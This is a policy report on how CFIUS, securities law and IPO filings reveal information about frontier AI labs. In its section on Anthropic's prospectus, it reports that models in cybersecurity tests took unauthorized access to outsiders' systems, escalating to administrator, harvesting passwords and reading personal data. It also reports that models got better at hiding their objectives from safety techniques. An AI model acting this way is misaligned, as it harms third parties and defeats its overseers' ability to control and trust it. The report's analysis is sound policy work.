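The clearest public case involves Rain AI, a chip start-up. Prosperity7, a venture capital firm owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in its $25 million funding round in 2022. CFIUS reviewed the investment and told Prosperity7 to unwind it, according to Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Prosperity7 sold its shares. The round was tiny by the AI industry's standards, so a deal's small size does not guarantee that CFIUS will leave it alone.

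Prosperity7, the Saudi investor forced to sell its stake in an American company, was still able to invest in AI abroad. Schwartz (2025) notes in *Thicker Than Artificial Intelligence* that it became the only foreign investor in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI in May 2024.

The review of another chip company, Cerebras, became public because Cerebras planned to list its shares. It disclosed in its 2024 prospectus that CFIUS was examining an investment by G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi. The two companies changed the terms so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the deal.

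Foreign governments have since put much larger sums into the companies that train frontier models:

| Investor | Known stakes in frontier developers |
|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic and xAI |
| GIC and Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic |

MGX stands out because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). It co-led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round with backing from Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). It later joined the $65 billion round.

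The Qatari fund took part in Anthropic's $13 billion round in 2025, according to EnterpriseAM. It also took part in xAI's $20 billion round, according to a company announcement reproduced in UAE Preferred's *MGX Joins Record $20B xAI Funding Round*. The evidence for the Singaporean stakes comes from a newsletter, Aroko, which describes GIC and Temasek as anchor investors in Anthropic's latest round.

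No CFIUS review of any of these stakes appears to be public, but that is weak evidence that none took place, since CFIUS can't announce a review and the companies may prefer not to. The funds may have filed and received clearance, or they may have accepted shares without any of the rights that would allow a review. The difference matters to security officials. A foreign government's adviser who chaired a fund with only shares might know little more than a newspaper reader, but with technical access to three rival labs he could know more about frontier AI in the US than most American officials do.

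Investors from the United Arab Emirates were involved in eight filings about critical technology companies in 2025, according to CFIUS's public statistics, which don't include the names of the investors or the companies.

### What CFIUS did in 2025

| Activity | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Declarations assessed | 140, including 51 mandatory ones |
| Full notices reviewed | 207 |
| Notices that led to an investigation | 114 |
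| Notices withdrawn | 61, of which the parties refiled 51 |
| Notices that led to mitigation measures or conditions | 25 |
| Unfiled deals that prompted an official inquiry | 62 |
| Requests to file a deal that nobody had filed | 9 |
| Site visits to check compliance | 40, down from 79 in 2024 |

CFIUS cleared about two thirds of all cases within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting time lost to shutdowns, so most filings evidently raised no serious concerns. The 347 declarations and notices came from industries as different as mining, insurance and aerospace. The tables have no separate category for AI, so they don't show how many filings involved AI developers.

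CFIUS used press reports, tips, commercial databases and classified intelligence to identify thousands of possible deals that the parties hadn't filed, and looked closely at 90 of them. A frontier developer's funding round is hard to miss, because the developer usually announces it. Staff could more easily overlook a foreign investor who bought employees' shares through an intermediary, or an existing investor whose rights had quietly grown. Covington's lawyers have seen many inquiries into investors from allied countries, so an unfiled Gulf or Singaporean deal could still draw attention.

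### A fast track for known investors

The Trump administration wants more investment from allies and has promised to make reviews easier for them. The Treasury announced a Known Investor Program in May 2025 and launched a pilot later that year. The eligibility criteria it proposed in February 2026 focus on an investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or adversary countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). They don't limit the program to particular countries. A sovereign fund that invests often could be a natural candidate. A Treasury official expected the full program to start in 2027, according to Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026).

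The program could help the government learn more about investors, because they provide detailed information before they have a particular deal to file. But it depends on the government knowing who owns a friendly investor. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* gives the example of a German company that wanted to buy another German company with American operations. CFIUS raised concerns because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm.

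The risk with AI companies is that staff will review a trusted investor's filing more quickly and ask fewer questions about the lab itself. Covington doesn't expect this, since the law still requires a thorough review of the American company. Covington describes the pilot's results so far as mixed, with heavy paperwork and no clear gain in speed.

### One company at a time

A CFIUS review could cover nearly everything a security official would want to know about an AI developer, including the subjects the FTC's studies left out. CFIUS staff can ask about model weights, break-ins, employee vetting and unreleased models in a single case, and expect answers within days. If the parties file early enough, staff can ask these questions before a foreign investor gets access.

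But only certain foreign deals can trigger a review. Foreign investors can buy ordinary shares in Alphabet or Meta on the stock market without getting a board seat or a technical briefing, so these purchases don't normally prompt CFIUS to examine Google DeepMind or Meta's AI teams. Now that Anthropic has listed, it too can raise money from investors who have no chance to negotiate special rights. Once a developer goes public, CFIUS may have fewer occasions to question it.

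CFIUS also generally can't review a foreign company that builds a new American data center or laboratory instead of buying into an existing business. The August 2026 strategy said the administration intended to work with Congress on monitoring the riskiest of these projects.

Even a thorough review goes out of date, because it shows the government only how the lab protected its models when the lab answered CFIUS's questions. The lab may release a much stronger model later that year. If CFIUS clears the deal without conditions, it has no continuing right to ask how the lab protects its models.

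### How a mitigation agreement prolongs the view

A mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions that CFIUS attaches to a deal, gives the government that continuing right. The conditions may, for example, limit an investor's access to technology. Some of the terms that CFIUS used in 2025 would suit an AI lab well, such as restricting technical information to authorized people, separating computer networks, and getting officials' approval before foreigners visit. Some companies also had to appoint a government-approved security officer or board member.

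The government then has to check that the company keeps its promises. Officials can require regular reports, inspect records and systems, interview staff and hire outside auditors. In the 3 percent stake example, an agreement might let the fund keep its observer but bar its engineers from the model weights. To check this, officials would need an up-to-date list of everyone who can access the weights, along with logs of who has done so. This monitoring would keep informing officials about the lab's security long after the investment was made.

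A mitigation agreement can also require a company to report incidents. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for violating its agreement by failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and failing to report some of the incidents promptly. A similar requirement for a frontier developer could alert officials to an attempted theft while they could still act on it.

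At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. It cleared only 15 of the 2025 notices with a mitigation agreement or order, and 23 older agreements ended during the year. President Trump's February 2025 investment policy calls for specific steps that a company can finish by a set date rather than open-ended obligations. This is easier for companies, but it is the open-ended obligations that keep them supplying information to CFIUS.

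How CFIUS treats an investment also depends on the kind of risk it poses. If CFIUS can review a minority stake in a lab only because of the lab's user data, the Justice Department would ordinarily lead the case. Covington reports that the department has become less insistent on mitigation in cases about personal data when the investor has no close tie to China or another country of concern. The department secured mitigation in 14 percent of the cases it led in fiscal year 2025, less than half its average over the previous five years. A Gulf fund investing in a chatbot company might well be approved without conditions, unless officials were worried about the fund's links to China.

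The conditions must also address a risk that the foreign investment creates. CFIUS could require a lab to report whenever the fund's engineers accessed or tried to access its model weights, but it would have trouble justifying a duty to report every test result that showed a dangerous capability. If the fund sold its shares, the reason for the agreement would disappear, and the government would lose its right to inspect the lab.

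## What securities law requires of AI companies that stay private

Securities law applies to almost any sale of shares, whoever the buyer is, whereas CFIUS can review an investment only if it gives a foreigner control or certain rights. Since 1933 a company that offers shares has had to register the offering with the SEC and publish a prospectus, unless an exemption applies. Private AI labs have raised all their money under exemptions. In March 2026 OpenAI secured $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO*. Anthropic raised a third less than that when it went public eight months later.

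### Selling shares without a prospectus

The main exemption covers sales that don't involve a public offering. In 1953 the Supreme Court said this exemption is for buyers who can "fend for themselves" and so don't need the law's help to get information.

Companies usually rely on a more precise version of the exemption, Rule 506(b) of the SEC's Regulation D. The SEC's *Private Placements* (2024) explains that a company can raise unlimited money from any number of accredited investors if it doesn't advertise the offering. Accredited investors are mostly institutions and people who have more than $1 million, not counting their home, or who earn more than $200,000 a year. The company may also sell to up to 35 other people who understand investing, but must give them financial statements and other documents.

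A private AI company doesn't have to give accredited investors any particular document. Investors putting in billions will normally insist on seeing the accounts and questioning the managers, but the company doesn't have to send the SEC what it tells them. The North Dakota Securities Department's *Informed Investor Advisory* warns that regulators don't review private offerings. Officials may therefore learn about a lab's finances from the newspapers. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) notes that Anthropic's first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion became public because the Wall Street Journal reported figures the company had shared with investors.

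### Everything in xAI's Form D

A company that uses Rule 506(b) must file a short public notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. xAI's *Form D* (2024), filed on December 5 of that year, is a file of about seven kilobytes. These are its main entries, including the figures in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Wraps Up $6 Billion in Funding in Latest Round* (2024):

| Item | xAI's entry |
|---|---|
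| Company | X.AI Corp., a Nevada corporation with an office in Palo Alto |
| Exemption | Rule 506(b) |
| Amount raised | $6 billion |
| Number of investors | 97 |
| Smallest investment | $77,593 |
| Revenue | Not given |

The form also requires the names of directors and executives, any sales commissions, and how much of the money will go to insiders. xAI named Elon Musk and Jared Birchall on its first Form D, a year earlier, according to CoinDesk (2023). The form does not cover the company's valuation, its products or who its investors are.

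xAI later named many of the 97 investors itself. OODA Loop's *xAI Valuation Reaches Over $40 Billion After $6 Billion Funding Round* lists state-backed funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Oman among them. A security official who had only the form would not have known that any foreign government was involved. Even the company's own announcements can leave out a good deal. When xAI announced its $20 billion round in January 2026, it didn't give individual investors' amounts or separate debt from shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026).

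Form D also goes out of date. Under the SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017), a company doesn't have to amend the form just because its revenue or number of investors has changed, or for anything that happens after the offering ends. If a foreign fund bought an employee's xAI shares a year later, the form would stay the same.

A company that fails to file Form D doesn't lose the exemption. In December 2024 the SEC penalized three late filers, but the largest penalty was $195,000. A company can also legally avoid filing by relying on the statute's general exemption instead of Rule 506(b), although it is then less certain that its offering qualifies.

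### How 8,300 owners can count as 903

Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires even an unlisted company to register if it has more than $10 million in assets and enough shareholders at the end of its financial year. Cooley GO's *What is the 500 stockholder rule* gives the threshold as 2,000 holders in total, or 500 who aren't accredited investors. The company must then publish annual and quarterly reports, as a listed company does.

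The old limit was 500 holders of any kind. Google had passed it by the end of 2003, so it would have had to publish its accounts in the spring of 2004 even if it stayed private. It filed to go public that April. In 2012 Congress raised the limit to 2,000 and told the SEC not to count employees who had received their shares as pay.

The law also counts the names on the company's share register rather than the people who ultimately own the shares. KMK Law's *SEC Amendments Exchange Act Registration* explains that one broker may be the registered holder for many clients. An investment vehicle that pools its clients' money to buy a lab's shares works the same way. Suppose a private lab has these owners:

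| Owners | People or firms | Number counted |
|---|---|---|
| Funds and wealthy individuals on the share register | 900 | 900 |
| Current and former employees paid in shares | 5,000 | 0 |
| Clients of three investment vehicles | 2,400 | 3 |
| **Total** | **8,300** | **903** |

The lab is less than halfway to the limit. It would have to count the vehicles' clients only if it knew the vehicles existed mainly to get around the rule. A frontier developer that takes ordinary care can therefore probably stay below 2,000 for as long as it likes.

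### Private companies can keep quiet but can't lie

The SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers private share sales as well as public ones. It forbids false statements about material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would think important, and statements that mislead by leaving such facts out. *Firm Guidance* from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, likewise warns that information in private offerings must not mislead investors.

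In the best-known case, the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, in 2018 with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology. In 2025 the agency sued the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, for telling investors that AI completed purchases when contract workers were doing much of the work by hand.

The rule doesn't generally require a company to volunteer bad news. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that silence alone isn't enough for a claim under the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. Suppose a lab discovers that a foreign spy has copied its model weights. If it then tells new investors that nobody outside the company has ever obtained them, it commits fraud. If it says only that it takes security seriously, fraud is harder to prove. If it doesn't mention security and nobody asks, it may not have broken any rule.

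If the lab bought shares back from its employees, it would have to follow the rule that a company trading in its own shares must tell the other party anything important it knows or not trade. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a private drug company, for buying employees' shares cheaply without telling them that outside investors had valued the company much higher. But the lab would owe this information only to the employees selling shares, who would not have to pass it on to the government.

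The SEC learns more when it investigates, because it can subpoena documents and testimony from private companies, much as the FTC can with a civil investigative demand (CID). In November 2023, OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The Wall Street Journal reported the following February that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors. According to the report, the SEC had sent the company a subpoena in December and was looking at Altman's internal communications.

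The SEC's inquiry does not appear to have led to charges. A law firm that OpenAI's board hired to review the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it had not arisen from concerns about safety, finances or statements to investors. Since the SEC rarely explains why it drops an inquiry, outsiders can't tell whether it agreed with the firm. SEC staff may have read a good deal about how OpenAI was run, but they would have been looking for lies to investors. A dangerous test result would have interested them only if the company had misdescribed it.

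### What employees must learn, and what they can report

AI labs pay many of their staff partly in shares or options. Rule 701 lets a private company do this without registering the shares. But if it issues more than $10 million worth in 12 months, it must give the recipients financial statements and a description of the risks. A leading lab can pass that amount by hiring a few senior people.

The company gives these documents to employees without filing them with the SEC, and it can require employees to keep them confidential. In 2018 Credit Karma, then a private company, paid $160,000 to settle charges that it had issued nearly $14 million in options without the required disclosure. The disclosures may help an engineer decide whether to exercise an option, but risk descriptions written for that purpose are unlikely to include much about how the lab stores its weights.

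Employees could tell the government far more than it can learn from these documents. Rule 21F-17, which applies to private companies too, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up their right to a whistleblower reward. These rewards are 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects in a successful case worth more than $1 million.

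In July 2024 the Washington Post published a letter in which OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements with its staff. They alleged that OpenAI had:

- made employees waive their right to whistleblower rewards;
- required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- banned them from criticizing the company, without an exception for reports to the SEC.

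OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. It had already dropped the ban on criticism from its exit agreements that spring, after a public outcry over terms that let it threaten former employees' shares. The SEC doesn't appear to have brought a case. A fine would probably have meant little to OpenAI, since the SEC's largest for breaking this rule alone had been $18 million, on a unit of JPMorgan. The publicity may have done more than the rule to change the agreements.

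The rule also has a gap that matters for national security. It protects reports of possible securities violations, so it clearly covers an employee who thinks the lab lied to investors about a theft. It may not cover an employee who thinks a new model is dangerous but has no reason to believe anyone misled investors about it.

### What Microsoft and SpaceX revealed about their partners

A private lab can't always keep its affairs out of public filings, because its listed partners have to report to their own shareholders. Microsoft owns so much of OpenAI that accounting rules make it include a share of OpenAI's profits or losses in its own results. For the quarter that ended in September 2025, it reported that OpenAI's losses had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. Microsoft's 27 percent stake after that October's restructuring allows a rough estimate:

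- **OpenAI's loss for the quarter:** $3.1 billion ÷ 0.27 = about $11.5 billion

The true figure could be a few billion dollars higher or lower, because the $3.1 billion is after tax and the restructuring changed the size of the stake. Still, this was much more information than OpenAI had published. As late as June 2026, the company had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune.

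Microsoft's accounts also give an idea of OpenAI's future computing power. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion in unfulfilled commercial contracts. About 45 percent of that, or roughly $281 billion, was from OpenAI, most of it presumably for cloud computing. An official could tell from this that OpenAI was planning for enormous growth, but not when or where it would train its next model.

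SpaceX's prospectus revealed, according to Smalera, that Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month for exclusive use of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The contract runs until May 2029 and is worth over $40 billion. This information was public in May 2026, five months before Anthropic published its own prospectus. The location of that many chips is more useful than anything on Form D to a government that wants early warning of large training runs.

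But this kind of disclosure depends on whether the partner is a public company and how much the contract matters to its investors. SpaceX had to describe the contract because $15 billion a year mattered to its investors. If Anthropic had rented the same computers from a private company, neither side would have had to tell the public. A much smaller contract with Microsoft could also go unmentioned, since the amount would matter little to Microsoft's shareholders. Shareholders also have little reason to ask what an AI company does with the computers it rents, so even a very detailed filing is unlikely to cover the AI company's capability tests or break-ins.

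### What SEC staff see before the public

A private company gives the SEC much more information once it prepares to list. It can submit a draft registration statement confidentially, and SEC staff comment on it before the public sees it. Congress created this option for smaller companies in 2012, and the SEC extended it to companies of all sizes in 2017. Anthropic and OpenAI both used it in June 2026.

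The draft is nearly a full prospectus. It normally includes audited accounts, the largest shareholders, important contracts, lawsuits and a long list of risks, though the company may leave out some figures that it would have to replace before the public filing anyway. SEC staff have therefore probably known since June how much OpenAI earns and loses, while the public has had to estimate this from Microsoft's accounts.

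SEC staff check whether the draft is complete, clear and consistent with accounting rules. They usually reply with written questions in about a month, and the company revises the draft until they have no more questions. If OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were the best in the industry, staff might ask it to support the claim or delete it, but they would not test the safeguards.

Under Rule 418, however, staff can request background material beyond the draft, such as engineering or management reports from the past year on broad aspects of the company's business or products. An internal report on a model's dangerous capabilities might well qualify. But the rule is meant to help staff check the prospectus, so they would have to think to ask for such a report, and the company can usually get it back afterwards.

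The company also decides how long the confidential stage lasts. It must publish the registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, but it can delay those presentations or cancel the listing. If OpenAI abandoned its plans before filing publicly, the draft could stay confidential. SEC staff would have received detailed information about the company in 2026 but would have no right to an update in 2027.

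### Should the largest private companies have to disclose more?

The exemptions made more sense when a company could raise tens of billions of dollars only on the stock market. In 2025 companies raised nearly $2.4 trillion in more than 34,000 offerings under Regulation D. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press that the company's valuation would place it among the 15 biggest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American companies. If OpenAI failed, the damage would reach suppliers, lenders and pension funds that never had a chance to read its accounts.

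As a remedy, Senator Jack Reed proposed a bill in 2022 that would have made private companies report publicly if outsiders' shares were worth at least $700 million, or if the company had $5 billion in revenue and 5,000 employees. The year before, Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, had suggested a simpler change, reconsidering how Section 12(g) counts shareholders, but neither change happened.

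Opponents say that professional investors can demand whatever they need, and that public companies spend too much time and money on paperwork and worry too much about the next quarter. The paperwork objection is weak for the biggest labs. Friar said OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company". Short-term pressure is a more serious concern, because a lab that must please shareholders every three months may be less willing to delay a profitable model for safety reasons.

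The SEC under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, would rather persuade companies to list by reducing the burdens on listed ones. It proposed looser rules for that purpose in May 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Proposes Overhaul of Securities Offering and Public Company Reporting Frameworks*. But it is also making private markets more attractive. Lynn (2026), in *Back to School Edition*, expected proposals to widen the exemptions, and Law360's *SEC Proposes Expanding Private Market Access* reports on plans to let more Americans invest in private markets through funds. The economists Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa found that an earlier loosening of the private-market rules, in 1996, helped start-ups stay private for longer. If that happens again, easier rules for listed companies may not lead many more companies to list.

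National security complicates the argument for disclosure, since foreign intelligence services can read public filings. An annual report with the location and size of every data center would help them choose targets. Congress could avoid this by having the largest private companies report to the SEC confidentially. Advisers to large private funds have done so since 2012, to help regulators spot dangers to the financial system. But a confidential version of an ordinary annual report would still mostly cover finances, so Congress would have to add questions about model weights, break-ins and capability tests, which no investor-protection rule now requires companies to answer.

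## What AI companies disclose when they list their shares

A company that lists its shares must disclose much of what a private company can keep to itself. SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic published registration statements in 2026, so officials can now see what companies that train frontier models disclose under this requirement.

### What the SEC's forms ask for

Besides the accounts and the risk factors, a prospectus covers the business, the managers and their pay, and insiders' dealings with the company, as the table of contents in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows. Its description of lawsuits must include any that the company knows a government agency is planning. The company can black out sensitive terms in the contracts it attaches, and it leaves out anything the government has classified.

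A prospectus soon goes out of date, and SpaceX warned readers that its prospectus was accurate only as of the document's date. After listing, a company files an annual report on Form 10-K and shorter quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. It also files a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events, such as the departure of a senior executive or a major contract outside its ordinary business.

Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. It must include a section on cybersecurity, which Form S-1 doesn't require. The company has to explain how it manages serious cyber risks, whether it hires outside experts, which directors oversee the work, and what expertise the responsible managers have. A page or two describing committees and consultants will usually meet the requirement.

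| Information | What a listed company must disclose |
|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | No specific item, but dangers that could hurt investors belong in the risk factors |
| Models that only staff use | Research and development in general terms, if it matters to the business |
| Protection of model weights | How the company manages cyber risks in general, once a year |
| Safety and security incidents | Hacks of its own systems that are material to investors |
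| Training runs and computing capacity | Large spending commitments and important contracts |
| Foreign ownership and access | Anyone with more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares |
| Insider threats | No specific item |

Public companies may soon have to disclose less. In May 2026 the SEC proposed reducing their reporting requirements, and President Trump has called for reports every six months instead of every three. If IAPS is right that China's AI industry is seven to eight months behind, a half-yearly report could arrive after much of the US lead has gone.

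### Anthropic's $900 billion of computing commitments

Investors need to know about bills a company has already agreed to pay, so Anthropic gave many figures for computing. But its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on October 26, left the total blank, and readers who added up the figures got very different answers. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, put the total at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years. Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) put it at $750 billion, and the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) put it at roughly $800 billion.

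Anthropic disclosed a total of about $895.4 billion in compute commitments in an amendment on November 2 (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Eight days later it raised the figure again, to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| All purchases and leases, mostly for computing | $900.9 billion |
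| Due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Expected before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| Google's cloud (November 2 figure) | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon (October figure) | $110 billion |
| Microsoft (October figure) | $44.9 billion |

The bill for the first 12 months is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the company is counting on rapid growth. An official can also see which cloud companies Anthropic depends on and roughly when the spending will rise.

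The short-term spending may be more revealing. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. A company does this when it needs more computing than it planned, and Mills notes that Anthropic admitted underestimating its needs. A sudden jump in such spending could indicate a big training run, but it could also mean that customers were using Claude more.

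A total in dollars doesn't show which it was, how many chips the money buys, or where they are. The chips' locations may become harder to track if Anthropic sets up its own data centers, a plan that Forlini (2026) describes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from xAI, SpaceX's prospectus revealed the site and the monthly price. If Anthropic owns the building, there will be no lease for a listed landlord to report.

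### What Anthropic admitted about incidents and weapons

Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to outsiders during cybersecurity tests. In one case, according to Mills, a model found a password and used it to become an administrator. It then collected more passwords, changed system settings and accessed somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

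This disclosure is quite specific for a prospectus. An official could learn from it that the test environments were connected to the real internet and that at least one model continued after gaining access. Whether the same thing could happen again depends on what Anthropic changed afterwards, which an investor has less reason to ask about than an engineer does.

Anthropic also stated directly that its most capable models had shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). This statement is about existing models, and Anthropic could face lawsuits if it were false. But Anthropic named no model or test, so an official reading the statement would know that the danger exists without knowing how much help the models could give.

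The company also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. As a result, it said, its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The risk factors also cover disputes with the government. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The prospectus mentions the FTC's investigation as well. The government is the other party in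 both matters, so it learned little from these passages beyond how much Anthropic thinks it could lose.

### AI that does Anthropic's research

The most important new warning appeared in Anthropic's November 2 amendment, a week after the original filing. The company wrote that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules that become stricter as its models become more capable.

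A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), gives more of the new text. Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and on what it expects from its next models, and said that no existing model had crossed the threshold. It also admitted that it had been slow to notice a large acceleration in its research in the past, and that this could happen again. It said it didn't plan to let Claude design frontier models without effective human supervision, and was considering a policy change that would keep people in charge of their development.

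This may be the most useful passage in the filing for a security official, because it gives some warning about models before anyone outside the company can use them. A company would also be unlikely to include the admission about noticing too late in an advertisement.

凤凰网 notes that skeptics could read the passage as sales talk, because a model that improves itself would be very valuable. Mowshowitz calls such self-improvement Anthropic's core business plan and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

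Anthropic had already voluntarily published a good deal on the subject. *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Officials could track that measurement, whereas the filing gave them a warning and an admission. To judge how soon "imminently" is, they would need the internal estimates behind it.

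### Who owns and controls Anthropic

A prospectus must name anyone who holds more than 5 percent of a class of the company's voting shares. This rule works well for a small company, but at one as large as Anthropic it can leave very large stakes undisclosed. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a foreign state's fund with 3 percent of the company would own about $45 billion of shares, and the prospectus normally wouldn't have to name it.

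Non-voting shares don't count toward the 5 percent threshold. Anthropic has a class of them, Class N, held mainly by what it calls "strategic business partners".

Listing does create one new source of information about who owns a company, because large investment managers that do business in American markets must publish a list of their US-listed shares every quarter. Temasek, one of the Singaporean state investors reported to have bought into Anthropic, already files these lists. The first lists to include Anthropic should come out by mid-February 2027. They will show who owns the shares, but not whether an owner also receives technical briefings.

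Anthropic's filings contain much more about who can make decisions. The trust that elects most of the board is meant to consist of people with no financial stake in the company and with expertise in fields that include AI safety and national security. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a good governance body than a safety body. If so, the trust may be less help than expected to an official who wants a dangerous model delayed.

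### xAI is a small part of SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX had much less reason to write about AI because most investors were buying a rocket and satellite company. An AI problem large enough to move Anthropic's share price sharply might have little effect on SpaceX's. SpaceX's AI unit, which includes the social network X as well as xAI, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). That was about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter.

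The AI risks that attracted attention in SpaceX's filing were mostly legal. The company named as risks the EU's AI Act, California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, and some modes of its chatbot Grok, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Satter, Wang and Dastin describe a passage on official inquiries into sexualized images that Grok had produced. SpaceX wrote that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, and already had. A security official could learn from these disclosures which governments had objected to xAI's conduct, but little about how the company tests its models.

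Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group questioned whether SpaceX had tested xAI's assets for a fall in value. The group was also waiting for the SEC staff's comments on the filing. The SEC publishes such comments no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so the public could learn as early as mid-December 2026 whether the staff pressed Anthropic on safety.

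Financial reports disclose especially little about Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams, because they belong to companies that earn most of their money from advertising. Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for DeepMind. Investors, and officials who rely on the same reports, therefore learn most from a developer that lists as a separate company.

### When a fact is important enough to disclose

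Much of securities law depends on whether a fact is material. The Supreme Court defined the test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), where a shareholder claimed that two companies had left facts out of a document asking shareholders to approve a takeover. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, because it would significantly change the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test that covered anything a shareholder might find important, because it feared that companies would protect themselves by disclosing "an avalanche of trivial information".

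Dangers from AI mostly lie in the future, and the Supreme Court ruled on how to treat events that may never happen in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued. The Court said that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size, so even a small chance of something enormous can be material.

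Suppose Anthropic's managers think there is a 1 percent chance that one of its models will cause a disaster that costs the company $100 billion:

- **Expected loss:** 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion
- **Share of the company's value:** $1 billion ÷ $1.5 trillion = about 0.07%
- **Loss per $83 share:** about 6 cents

The shares closed more than $14 above the offering price on the first day of trading, according to Stan. Judging by that gain, an investor might reasonably ignore the risk.

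The calculation also counts only what shareholders would lose. Harm to everyone else matters only if it comes back to the company through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or new laws. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however much damage the company does. Here are three disasters, each with a 1 percent chance:

| Damage to outsiders | Expected damage to outsiders | Loss to shareholders | Expected loss to shareholders | Share of company's value |
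|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 0.07% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 0.07% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1.5 trillion | $15 billion | 1% |

In the first row, the company pays for all the damage. In the second row, the damage is ten times greater, but the company pays only a tenth of it, perhaps because the victims can't prove whose model was responsible. An investor would treat the two cases alike because the company pays the same amount in both, while a security official would care far more about the second. In the third row, the company goes bankrupt, and most of the damage falls on other people. Insurance may not help them much, since Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

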